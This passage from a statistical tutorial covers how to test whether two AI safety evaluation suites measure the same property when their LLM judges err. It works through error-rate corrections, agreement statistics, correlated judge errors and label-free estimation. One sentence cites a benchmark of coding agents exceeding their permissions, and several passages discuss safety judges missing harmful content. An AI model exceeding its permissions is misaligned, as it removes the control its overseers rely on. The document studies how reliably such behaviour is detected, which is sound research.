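The standard error also assumes that the 600 responses are independent. If they are ten responses to each of 60 prompts, a prompt that confuses one scorer may produce several disagreements at once. With a correlation of 0.3 between the outcomes for the same prompt, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 and z shrinks to about −2.1. The expanded audit in *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical reasoning about a cancer of the nose and throat, has 1,013 physician labels, but they come from 54 responses to only six patient cases. Rao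 and Callison-Burch recommend recomputing the statistic on repeated random samples of whole items, because sampling single verdicts understates the uncertainty when verdicts on the same item tend to be wrong together.

### What scoring error does to a covariance

Rejecting the hypothesis that the two suites measure the same property doesn't show how much the properties differ. Part of the 30% disagreement comes from scoring error, which the analyst needs to separate from true disagreement. The analyst can do this using the covariance of the two verdicts. If a positive is scored as 1 and a negative as 0, the covariance is the share of responses that both suites mark positive, minus pX pY. It is zero when the verdicts are unrelated.

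Let TX and TY be a response's true states on the two suites' properties, again 1 or 0. Scorer X marks a response positive with probability αX + JX TX, where J is Youden's 1 − α − β. This gives αX for a true negative and 1 − βX for a true positive. With independent errors, the probability that both scorers mark a given response positive is

(αX + JX TX)(αY + JY TY)

Averaging this over all responses gives the share that both scorers mark positive. The product of the two overall rates is (αX + JX πX)(αY + JY πY), where πX and πY are the prevalences of the two properties. After subtraction, every term that contains an α cancels, which leaves

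covariance of the verdicts = JX × JY × covariance of the true states

For suites X and Y, the multiplier is 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so scoring error removes nearly half of the covariance. If both suites measure the same property, the true covariance is π(1 − π) = 0.21, and the covariance between their verdicts should be 0.525 × 0.21 ≈ 0.110.

Independent scoring errors can weaken an association between two suites but can't create one, because they leave a true covariance of zero unchanged. The usual test of whether two suites are entirely unrelated therefore keeps its stated false-alarm rate, although it needs more responses to detect a real relationship.

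*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) applies the same relation to several classifiers of one property. The covariance between any two classifiers is then the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, and each number reflects that classifier's accuracy. Given enough unlabelled cases, the method can rank the classifiers without anyone checking their verdicts.

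### Recovering the true two-by-two table

Suppose that suites X and Y mark 31% and 37.5% of the responses positive, just as expected, but agree on only 70%. These three figures fix all four cells of the observed table. (The figures are rounded, so the cells don't correspond to whole numbers of responses.)

| | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.1925 | 0.235 |
| X positive, Y negative | 0.1175 | 0.065 |
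| X negative, Y positive | 0.1825 | 0.065 |
| Both negative | 0.5075 | 0.635 |
| Total disagreement | 0.300 | 0.130 |

The corrected column comes from applying the Rogan–Gladen correction twice. Suite Y marks 0.375 of all responses positive, and both suites mark 0.1925 positive. The share of all responses that Y marks positive and that are truly positive for X is therefore (0.1925 − 0.10 × 0.375) / 0.70 = 0.221. The same calculation for the responses that Y marks negative gives (0.1175 − 0.10 × 0.625) / 0.70 = 0.079. These sum to 0.30, the corrected prevalence for suite X.

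The next step corrects for suite Y's errors. Of the 0.30 truly positive for X, suite Y marks 0.221 positive, so the share truly positive for both is (0.221 − 0.15 × 0.30) / 0.75 = 0.235. Subtracting from the corrected prevalences gives the remaining cells.

In matrix form, each scorer has an error matrix whose columns are the true states and whose rows are the verdicts:

MX = [0.80 0.10; 0.20 0.90]

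MY = [0.90 0.15; 0.10 0.85]

A semicolon separates the rows. The observed table is MX × (true table) × MYᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. Inverting both matrices therefore gives

true table = MX⁻¹ × (observed table) × (MY⁻¹)ᵀ

The determinants of the two matrices are JX and JY, so inverting both matrices means dividing by JX × JY = 0.525. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, the inversion becomes useless if either scorer is barely informative, because the divisor is then close to zero.

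True disagreement is about 13%, less than half the disagreement between the verdicts. The covariance gives the same result. It is 0.1925 − 0.31 × 0.375 = 0.076 for the verdicts and 0.076 / 0.525 = 0.145 for the true states. Dividing the latter by π(1 − π) = 0.21 gives a true correlation of about 0.69, so the two properties overlap heavily but are not the same.

When the corrected prevalences are equal, there is a shortcut to the true correlation. Unrelated properties would give an agreement of 0.5475 and identical ones 0.768. The observed 0.70 is 69% of the way from the first figure to the second, so the true correlation is 0.69. Dividing the observed κ of 0.34 by its ceiling of 0.49 gives the same value.

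Sampling error is still large after the correction. With 600 responses, the 95% interval for true disagreement is about 13% ± 7 points, compared with ±4 points for the uncorrected 30%. With 60 responses, the margin is ±22 points, so the interval includes zero.

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem in surveys. In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), Irwin Bross gave the example of a large mental health survey that has to classify people by their answers to a set of questions because it cannot get a psychiatric diagnosis for everyone. Walter and Irwig describe a later method by Barron for two diseases recorded with error. The true table has three free numbers and the scorers have four error rates, so there are seven unknowns, but the observed table gives only three numbers. Fixing the four error rates makes the problem solvable.

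Barron focused on the odds ratio, the odds that Y is positive when X is positive divided by the odds that Y is positive when X is negative. It is 4.6 in the observed table and about 36 in the corrected one. The loss from scoring error looks far larger in the odds ratio than in the correlation, so a reader needs to know which measure a paper has corrected.

Recovering the table requires a stronger assumption than testing for identity does. If the properties differ, suite X's error rates must be the same whether or not a response has suite Y's property. Suppose X looks for harmful instructions and Y looks for hostile language. If hostile wording makes X's scorer raise more false alarms, the correction will count those false alarms as true overlap. The correction can also produce negative shares. If X and Y agreed on 80% of responses, each disagreement cell would come out at about −0.03. A negative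 share can be sampling error, but in a large sample it means the error rates are wrong or the errors aren't independent.

### Comparing the corrected prevalences

If two suites measure the same property on the same responses, the true prevalence must also be the same for both. Suite X's score corrects to 0.30, as in the audit example, and suite Y's corrects to (0.375 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.30, so the 6.5-point gap between the published scores disappears. The standard error of the difference between the corrected scores is about 3 points, so a remaining gap of up to 6 points would not have been surprising.

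Suites X and Y therefore pass this check but fail the test of agreement. Both have the same number of positives, but about 39 of the 600 responses are truly positive for X alone and another 39 for Y alone.

The prevalence check is most useful when one suite has a narrower definition. Suppose suite Y counts only harmful help that a reader could use, and that this covers two thirds of suite X's positives and nothing else. The true prevalences are then 30% for X and 20% for Y, but the published scores would be 31% and 30%, so the suites would appear to match. The corrected prevalences differ by ten points, or about 3.4 standard errors. Agreement would be 0.723, which is 2.6 standard errors below 0.768, so the agreement test would also detect the difference, but less clearly.

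A chi-squared test can combine both checks. The observed table has three free numbers, and if the suites measure a single property with known error rates, only π must be estimated, which leaves two degrees of freedom. For suites X and Y, comparing the observed cells with those expected under the best-fitting π gives a statistic of about 17, far above the 5% critical value of 5.99.

### Why agreement statistics can conflict

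The phi coefficient (φ) is the ordinary correlation between two sets of binary verdicts:

φ = covariance / √(pX(1 − pX) pY(1 − pY))

According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the Pearson, Spearman and Matthews coefficients and Kendall's τb all equal φ on binary data, so a paper that reports several of them is reporting the same number more than once. If the two suites measure the same property and their errors are independent, φ is the product of the two scorers' correlations with the truth. Scorers X and Y correlate with the truth at 0.69 and 0.71, so we should expect a φ of at most 0.49 between them.

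Rao and Callison-Burch also show that κ is never further from zero than φ. The two are equal when both scorers mark the same share of responses positive, and κ shrinks relative to φ as the shares move apart. Suppose a strict scorer raises no false alarms but misses half the positives (α = 0, β = 0.50), and a lenient one catches every positive but raises many false alarms (α = 0.25, β = 0). At a prevalence of 20%, they mark 10% and 40% of responses positive. They measure the same property but agree on 70% of responses, the same rate as suites X and Y.

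The table includes two statistics meant to be less sensitive to prevalence. Gwet's AC1 replaces κ's chance agreement with 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two positive rates. Bangdiwala's B is the sum of the squared shares of the two matching cells, divided by κ's chance agreement.

| Statistic | X and Y, expected if one property | X and Y, observed | Strict and lenient scorers, one property |
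|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| κ | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| φ | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| AC1 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Raw agreement doesn't distinguish the strict and lenient scorers, which measure the same property, from suites X and Y, which truly disagree on 13% of responses. Kappa wrongly ranks X and Y as the closer pair. The other three measures rank the pairs correctly here, but their values still depend on error rates and prevalence, and none reaches 1 for two suites that measure the same thing.

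Gwet prefers AC1 because it stays high for accurate raters at any prevalence. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared AC1 with κ, B and other coefficients and recommended B. Both recommendations are for summarising how well raters agree. When testing whether two suites measure the same property, which coefficient we choose matters less than whether we compare its observed value with the value expected from the error rates.

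Kappa can also rise unexpectedly when two raters differ more in how often they mark cases positive but their raw agreement stays the same. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters who mark 60% and 70% of cases positive agree on 60% of cases, and κ is 0.13. If they mark 60% and 30% positive and still agree on 60% of cases, κ is 0.26. Kappa is higher for the second pair because their chance agreement is lower, so the same raw agreement exceeds chance by more.

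*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that exceed their permissions, reports that one judge model had a κ of 0.85 with human labels on one measure and slightly below zero on two others. The paper attributes most scores this low to the rarity of violations, since a few disagreements can push κ to zero when nearly every label is negative. That is plausible, but a judge that missed every violation would also have a κ of about zero and high raw agreement. Distinguishing the two cases would require the judge's false-negative rate, and estimating that would take a sample with many more violations.

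*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside κ because some safety labels are almost always "no".

Raw agreement can exceed κ even when labels are evenly split, because κ subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a dataset with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a κ of 0.59 as an example of what happens when one category dominates. But these figures imply a chance agreement of 0.51. If the ratings were binary, that is almost exactly what evenly split labels would produce, so a dominant category would not explain the gap.

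A paper should publish the full two-by-two table and each scorer's α and β so that others can test its suite against another one. Readers can then compute every statistic above and its expected value. *NPCBench* comes close to this for its judges, reporting sensitivity and specificity separately and positive rates beside κ.

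## Shared errors, uncertain error rates and missing labels

Suites X and Y agreed on 70% of 600 responses, 3.9 standard errors below the 76.8% expected if both measure the same property. That calculation assumed that the two scorers' errors are independent and that the four error rates are exactly right. The first assumption is doubtful when the scorers are language models, and the second is doubtful when the rates come from small audits.

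### Why judge models make the same mistakes

Language models used as judges may make the same errors because they learn from overlapping text and developers train them with similar methods. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, add that models share benchmarks and synthetic data, and that some learn from the outputs of others. If an apology at the start of a harmful answer misleads one judge, it will probably mislead another with similar training. Judges may also share errors because some responses are hard for any reader to assess.

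*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of how often models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

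This measure doesn't work for pass/fail verdicts. Two scorers that are both wrong always give the same verdict, so the measure would be 100% for any pair. Newer papers code each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate the two scorers' errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct label. Over 1,000 items the average error correlation was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. For k judges with an average error correlation r, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

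k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is about 2.2 for Kohli's nine. The panel's accuracy was 22 points lower than independent voting would have achieved. Kohli grouped the items by how much the annotators disagreed, to see whether hard items explained the gap, and they accounted for only 7% of it (14% with finer groups).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the most recent figures, for judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using different companies' models didn't lower the correlation, which was 0.42 across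 companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between one of these frontier models and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues suspect that similarly capable models share more errors, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of the frontier result. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and two judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs. Both judges would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.46, because both disagree with nearly every wrong label. Under the same assumption, the correlation between a frontier judge and one that is right 66% of the time would be 0.10, close to the 0.07 observed. Between two of the weaker judges it would be only 0.02, so their observed correlation of about 0.2 must have another source. Hossain and colleagues flipped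 up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they ran that check on the weaker judges, where wrong labels have the least effect.

When judges share errors, counting votes instead of responses also overstates the statistical significance of a result. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten open-weight judges favoured the better answers. In one category of questions, 28% of the samples gave a significant result only if the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent. Even if a suite collects several judges' votes on each response, the sample size for a test of agreement is the number of responses.

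### How shared errors change expected agreement

Let c1 be the covariance of the two scorers' errors among true positives. It equals the share of true positives that both scorers miss, minus βXβY. Let c0 be the covariance of their errors among true negatives. It equals the share of true negatives that both scorers mark as positive, minus αXαY. If the errors are independent, both covariances are zero.

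If the error rates stay fixed and the scorers miss more of the same positives, they must also catch more of the same positives. Each extra joint miss therefore comes with an extra joint catch, and agreement among true positives rises by 2c1. The same holds for negatives, so expected agreement rises by

2π × c1 + 2(1 − π) × c0

If errors among positives have correlation r, then c1 = r√(βX(1 − βX)βY(1 − βY)), which is 0.12r for suites X and Y. The same formula with the false-positive rates gives c0 = 0.107r.

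| Errors of the two scorers | c1 | c0 | Expected agreement if X and Y measure one property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | −0.020 | −0.015 | 0.735 |
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0.768 |
| Correlation 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.815 |
| Correlation 0.56 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.892 |
| Coincide as often as possible | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.935 |

The correlations of 0.21 and 0.56 are only a guide here, because Hossain and colleagues didn't calculate them separately for positives and negatives in a suite like X or Y.

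Positively correlated errors raise the expected figure, so they make the observed 70% even stronger evidence against the idea that X and Y measure one property. They are a bigger problem when two suites agree well. In the last section's corrected table, X and Y truly disagreed on 13% of responses, or 78 out of 600, and independent errors brought their agreement down to 70%. If the scorers' errors instead correlated at about 0.35 on the responses where the two properties coincide, agreement would be 76.8%. That is exactly what an analyst who assumed independence would expect from a single property, so the analyst would miss all 78 disagreements. Kohli's average correlation was higher than 0.35, so two suites could easily pass the test merely because both use a language-model judge.

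Analysts can measure c1 and c0 by running both scorers on the same audited responses. Medical researchers do this for pairs of diagnostic tests, and Ausvet's online calculator *Compare two tests* gives the covariance of two tests' sensitivities when everyone in the sample is infected. Among 100 true positives, scorers X and Y should miss about 2 of the same responses if their errors are independent, 4 or 5 if the errors correlate at 0.21, and 9 if they correlate at 0.56. A sample this size can therefore reveal strong dependence but not weak dependence.

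Pairing a frontier judge with a small open-weight one would lower the correlation, but the small judges in Hossain and colleagues' comparison were right on only 66% of pairs. A scorer that weak has a J of about 0.3, and the expected agreement between two suites that measure the same property would be barely above chance.

### A range that needs no independence assumption

If two suites measure one property, each response has one true state, and the verdicts can differ only when at least one scorer is wrong. Scorer X is wrong on 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 13% of responses and scorer Y on 13.5%. Their verdicts can't differ on more than 26.5% of responses, however the errors are related, so agreement must be at least 73.5%. In general, the minimum is

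1 − π(βX + βY) − (1 − π)(αX + αY)

as long as βX + βY and αX + αY are each at most 1. If βX + βY exceeds 1, the scorers can't avoid missing some of the same positives, and the minimum agreement among positives becomes βX + βY − 1. The same adjustment applies to the false-positive rates.

Agreement is highest when the errors overlap as much as the rates allow. Scorer X misses 20% of positives and Y misses 10%, so they must still differ on at least 10% of positives, and similarly on 5% of negatives. The maximum is

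1 − π|βX − βY| − (1 − π)|αX − αY|

which is 0.935. Two suites that measure one property with these scorers could agree on anything from 73.5% to 93.5% of responses.

The observed 70% is below this range, which starts at 73.5%. If the four error rates are exact and the sample is representative, X and Y must truly disagree on at least 3.5% of responses. But with 600 responses, the standard error at 73.5% is 1.8 points, so the shortfall is only 1.9 standard errors, compared with 3.9 under independence.

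The lower end of the range is probably too optimistic for two judge models, because it assumes they never err on the same item. It could be realistic for different kinds of scorers. For example, a keyword filter might miss harmful instructions that follow an apology, while a judge model catches those but misses instructions hidden in computer code.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same logic without an audit. If two judges grade the same work differently, they can't both be perfect. An analyst can set a required accuracy and check whether any possible answer key would let both judges reach it. X and Y disagree on 30% of responses, so no key could make both right on more than 85%. A failed check doesn't show which judge is too inaccurate, and agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

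The prevalence check in the last section doesn't need independent errors either, because it corrects each suite's score separately. Dependence affects only the standard error of the difference. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give a version for analysts who know only upper limits on α and β. With p as the share that a scorer marks positive, the true rate must satisfy

(p − α) / (1 − α) ≤ π ≤ p / (1 − β)

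With the audited rates as limits, suite X's score of 31% allows a prevalence from 23% to 39%, and suite Y's score of 37.5% allows 26% to 42%. These ranges overlap widely. If they didn't overlap, the suites couldn't share one set of true states, regardless of how their errors were related.

### Adding the uncertainty from audits

Now suppose the error rates come from an audit of 100 true positives and 100 true negatives for each scorer, with different responses for X and Y. The estimates equal the values above, with standard errors of 4.0 points for βX, 3.0 for βY, 3.0 for αX and 3.6 for αY.

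Each of these errors carries over to the expected agreement. Raising αX by one point lowers the agreement among true negatives by 1 − 2αY = 0.70 points, and negatives make up 70% of responses, so expected agreement falls by 0.49 points. The corresponding figures are 0.56 for αY, 0.24 for βX and 0.18 for βY. With π fixed at 0.30 and separate audits, the standard error of the expected agreement is

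√((0.24 × 4.0)² + (0.18 × 3.0)² + (0.49 × 3.0)² + (0.56 × 3.6)²) ≈ 2.7 points

Sampling error from the 600 responses adds 1.7 points, which brings the combined standard error to 3.2 points, so a shortfall of 6.8 points is only 2.1 standard errors. For the minimum of 0.735, a one-point error in either false-positive rate has a larger effect, 0.70 points, and the combined standard error is 4.0 points.

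| Assumption about errors | Expected agreement | Shortfall with exact rates | Shortfall with audited rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.768 | 3.9 standard errors | 2.1 standard errors |
| Never coincide | 0.735 | 1.9 standard errors | 0.9 standard errors |

With audited rates, the evidence that X and Y measure different properties barely passes the usual 5% threshold if errors are assumed to be independent, and falls well short without that assumption. Uncertainty about π would weaken the evidence further, as would having several responses to the same prompt. The conclusion therefore changes from "different" to "undetermined".

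Auditing about 340 positives and 340 negatives per scorer would bring the shortfall under independence back to 3 standard errors. But no audit of the separate error rates, however large, could bring the shortfall measured from 0.735 above 1.9 standard errors, because the number of scored responses would limit precision even if those rates were known exactly.

Running both scorers on the same 100 positives and 100 negatives would be more efficient. The analyst could then calculate expected agreement by weighting the agreement observed in each group by prevalence, without assuming anything about how the scorers' errors are related. If the errors correlated at 0.21, expected agreement would be 0.815. The observed 0.70 would be about 3.4 standard errors below that, and the verdict would again be "different".

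### Two scorers without trusted labels

Without an audit, an analyst can still try to infer the error rates from the pattern of verdicts, but only if there are at least as many equations as unknowns. S scorers can produce 2ˢ combinations of verdicts for each response. The shares of these combinations sum to 1, so each population of responses provides 2ˢ − 1 equations. The unknowns are two error rates per scorer and one prevalence per population.

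| Scorers | Populations | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

These counts assume independent errors. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that without any restriction on dependence or error rates, verdicts from even a large panel of judges don't narrow the range of possible prevalences. If each combination of verdicts were equally common among truly positive and truly negative items, any prevalence from 0 to 1 would fit the data. Requiring that positive items receive at least as many positive verdicts as negative items do doesn't help, since equality still satisfies that condition.

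Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solved the two-test case by applying both tests to two populations with different prevalences. For AI suites, the populations could be responses from two models. Suppose X marks 31% of model 1's responses positive and 17% of model 2's, while Y marks 37.5% and 22.5%. The covariance between X's and Y's verdicts is 0.11025 for model 1 and 0.04725 for model 2.

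A scorer's positive rate is α + Jπ, so the gap between the two models is J(π1 − π2), which is 0.14 for X and 0.15 for Y. Multiplying the gaps gives

JX × JY × (π1 − π2)² = 0.021

Each covariance equals JX × JY × π(1 − π), as in the last section. Dividing the covariances by 0.021 removes the unknown J values:

π1(1 − π1) = 5.25(π1 − π2)²

π2(1 − π2) = 2.25(π1 − π2)²

One solution is π1 = 0.30 and π2 = 0.10. The other is π1 = 0.70 and π2 = 0.90, which would make both scorers worse than chance. Ruling that out gives JX = 0.14/0.20 = 0.70 and αX = 0.31 − 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.10. The same steps recover all four true error rates without any labels.

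*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the method's assumptions: at least two populations, the same sensitivity and specificity in all of them, and independent errors given the true state. Assuming the same sensitivity and specificity is risky for AI suites, because a scorer may misread one model's refusals more often than another's. The prevalences also have to differ clearly, since the calculation divides by a quantity that depends on the difference. Adding c1 and c0 would raise the number of unknowns to eight, but there are only six equations.

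### Three or more scorers

With three scorers, one population is enough. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, solves the seven equations exactly, an approach called algebraic evaluation. Let C12, C13 and C23 be the covariances between pairs of scorers. Let T be the average product of all three scorers' deviations from their own positive rates. Under independence, and if all three scorers have a positive J, the prevalence is

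π = ½(1 − T / √(T² + 4 × C12 × C13 × C23))

Changing the minus sign before the fraction to a plus gives the mirror solution, as with Hui and Walter's method. Once π is known, the covariances give each scorer's J, and the positive rates then give α and β.

The formula can also return impossible answers, such as complex numbers or error rates outside 0 to 1, which are a sign that the errors aren't independent. Treating the majority vote as the truth always produces plausible rates, so the analyst never sees such a sign.

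NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, documentation for a software package that implements the method, describes a test in which Gemini Pro, a Mistral model and GPT-4-Turbo checked 281 pieces of arithmetic reasoning for mistakes. The algebraic estimate was that 77.6% contained mistakes, but the true figure was 84.3%. The Mistral model's estimated accuracy on correct reasoning was 103.6%, which is impossible. The largest error covariance between any two judges was only about 0.012, which the documentation presents as a success for using different companies' models. But the judges were so weak that even this covariance was enough to make the estimates badly wrong. The Mistral model's J was 0.09 and GPT-4-Turbo's was 0.37, and about two thirds of the covariance between their verdicts came from shared errors.

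The method can also fail while giving a result that looks plausible. Corrada-Emmanuel describes "blind spots" where a scorer is nearly as likely to give a verdict when that verdict is wrong as when it is right. In these cases, even a slight dependence between the other scorers' errors has a large effect on the result.

Dawid and Skene published a more widely used method in 1979, for doctors whose assessments of patients differed. It alternates between two steps:

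1. Treat the current guesses about each response's true state as labels, and use them to estimate the prevalence and every scorer's α and β. The first guesses can come from a majority vote.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each response is positive, then return to step 1 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose X and Y mark a response positive and a third scorer, with the same error rates as X, marks it negative. If the current prevalence is 0.30, the odds that the response is truly positive are

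(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.80 / 0.10) × (0.90 / 0.15) × (0.20 / 0.90) ≈ 4.6

or a probability of 82%. The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. If Y merely repeated X's verdicts, its vote would add nothing and the probability would be 43%. The algorithm would still count the vote, and it would rate X and Y as more accurate because they so often agree.

Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting on the nine-judge panels. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels' accuracy and that of independent judges.

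Another option is to include the dependence in the model, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does, but this requires more scorers. If the dependence involves only pairs, and each pair has one error covariance among positives and another among negatives, four scorers give 15 equations for 21 unknowns, while five give 31 equations for 31 unknowns. Keeping each judge's votes separate, instead of only counting them, also helps. In a toxicity-labelling example with three judges, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer found that this roughly halved the range of possible prevalences, though they also used calibrated error rates.

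### Repeated verdicts from one judge

If one judge gives several verdicts on each response, and those verdicts are independent given the true state, the number of positive verdicts follows one binomial distribution for true negatives and another for true positives. Three verdicts per response then provide enough equations to estimate α, β and π.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open-weight judges, three prompts and two sets of items. Each judge checked each answer to a reasoning question against a reference ten times. On the evenly balanced set, verdicts on the same item correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The binomial model's 95% interval for the false-positive rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations of judge,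 prompt and set. A judge that misreads an answer usually misreads it all ten times, and these identical verdicts raise the binomial model's estimate of the judge's accuracy.

Their alternative is a beta-binomial model. Each response has its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution with mean α for true negatives and 1 − β for true positives. An extra parameter, ρ, is the correlation between verdicts on the same response. Estimating ρ as well raises the required number of verdicts to five, because with four, two different sets of error rates can sometimes fit the data equally well.

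On the balanced set, the new intervals contained the true false-positive rate 90% of the time, but they were 53 points wide on average, so they ruled out very little. In simulations where the true α + β was 25 points, the model underestimated it by about 10 points when ρ was 0.75 and 19 points when ρ was 0.90, and extra verdicts barely reduced the bias. Many of the real judges had correlations in that range.

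Labels were far more useful. Where J was about 0.16, labelling 5% of the items cut the average error in estimated prevalence from 29 points to 3. Zhang and Martinez note that this reduction overstates the benefit of a random sample, because their labelled items had nearly the same mix of positives and negatives as the full set.

### Why these methods can't establish a shared property

All of these methods assume that the scorers are judging the same true state. When there are exactly as many equations as unknowns, no equation is left to test that assumption, and a real difference between the suites raises the estimated error rates.

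Suppose an analyst applies Hui and Walter's method to the real suites X and Y, which agree on 70% of model 1's responses because their properties only partly overlap. Suppose also that the true correlation between the properties is 0.69 in model 2's responses, as in model 1's. The covariances are then 0.076 and 0.033 instead of 0.110 and 0.047, and the equations still have a plausible solution.

| | True value | Estimate if X and Y supposedly share one property |
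|---|---|---|
| αX | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| βX | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| αY | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| βY | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Prevalence, model 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Prevalence, model 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The fit is exact, so the analyst would conclude that the suites measure one property and that their scorers miss many positives. Only outside information, such as an audit that puts βX near 0.20, would reveal the mistake.

Adding scorers or populations can give more equations than unknowns. Four scorers on one population give 15 equations with nine unknowns, so the analyst can fit the model and check whether it reproduces all 15 figures. A poor fit could mean that two of the scorers share errors, or that they look for a slightly different property from the other two. In both cases the two scorers depart from the others on the same responses, so the analyst can't tell which explanation is right from the verdicts alone.

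The last section's test avoids this problem because the error rates are known and only the prevalence has to be estimated. However, the trusted labels must follow each suite's own definition. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that an answer key is logically one more test taker, and that a conflict may mean that the key is wrong or that there is no single truth.

If reviewers used suite X's definition to audit both scorers, they would count Y's genuine differences from X as errors. They would find αY = 0.22 and βY = 0.26 instead of 0.15 and 0.10. With those rates, the expected agreement equals the observed 70%, so the comparison would show no difference between the suites.

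## Correlating model scores and correcting for noise

The tests so far compared verdicts on the same responses. But most published suites share neither items nor scoring rules, so an analyst can only compare how the same models score on each. Suppose suites X and Y now have 200 items each and no items in common. Their scorers have the same error rates as before, with αX = 0.10, βX = 0.20, αY = 0.15 and βY = 0.10. The analyst runs a set of models through both suites and correlates their scores on X with their scores on Y.

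### What constant error rates do to a correlation

If a scorer's error rates are the same for every model, a model with true score π has an expected score of α + Jπ. That is 0.10 + 0.70π on suite X and 0.15 + 0.75π on suite Y. Across models, the covariance of the expected scores is JX × JY times the covariance of the true scores, just as it was for single verdicts. But the standard deviations of the expected scores also shrink, by JX and JY, so the factors cancel:

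correlation of expected scores = (JX JY × covariance) / (JX SDX × JY SDY) = correlation of true scores

Single verdicts don't allow this cancellation. A verdict is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation hardly changes when the scorer makes mistakes, and we would expect the correlation φ between X's and Y's verdicts to be at most 0.49. If X and Y measure the same property, the correlation between their model scores would be 1 with an unlimited number of items.

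Scoring error lowers reliability because real suites are finite. Suppose the models' true scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and each model gets its own random draw of 200 items. With perfect scoring, the sampling variance for a model with true score π is π(1 − π)/200. The average of π(1 − π) over the models is 0.30 − (0.30² + 0.10²) = 0.20, so the average sampling variance is 0.001. The variance of the true scores is 0.01, so reliability is 0.01/0.011, or 0.91. On suite X, scoring error shrinks the standard deviation to 0.07 but leaves the sampling noise almost the same, so reliability falls to 0.82.

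| | Perfect scoring | Suite X | Suite Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| SD of expected scores between models | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| SD of sampling noise | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Reliability | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Suite X would need about 430 items to regain a reliability of 0.91. The required number of items grows roughly in proportion to 1/J², as does the required size of an audit.

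All the models usually answer the same items, so an unusually hard batch lowers every score together and doesn't change the correlation. Only item effects that differ between models count as noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the difference between two models on the same question typically has a variance of about p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. Separately drawn questions would give about twice that. If this held for suite X, its noise variance would halve and its reliability would be about 0.90.

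Because of this cancellation, the method also can't detect some real differences between suites. If suite Y used a narrower definition that covered two thirds of suite X's positives in every model, its true scores would be two thirds of X's and the correlation would still be 1. Comparing corrected prevalences would reveal this difference, but it requires both suites to score the same responses.

### The correction for attenuation

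Write each observed score as an expected score plus noise. If the noise on one suite is unrelated to the expected scores and to the noise on the other suite, it adds nothing to the covariance between the two. It does add to each variance. Reliability, written ρ, is the variance of the expected scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, so each observed standard deviation is too large by a factor of 1/√ρ. The observed correlation is therefore

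r(observed) = r(true) × √(ρX ρY)

and dividing by the square root gives the correction for attenuation:

r(true) = r(observed) / √(ρX ρY)

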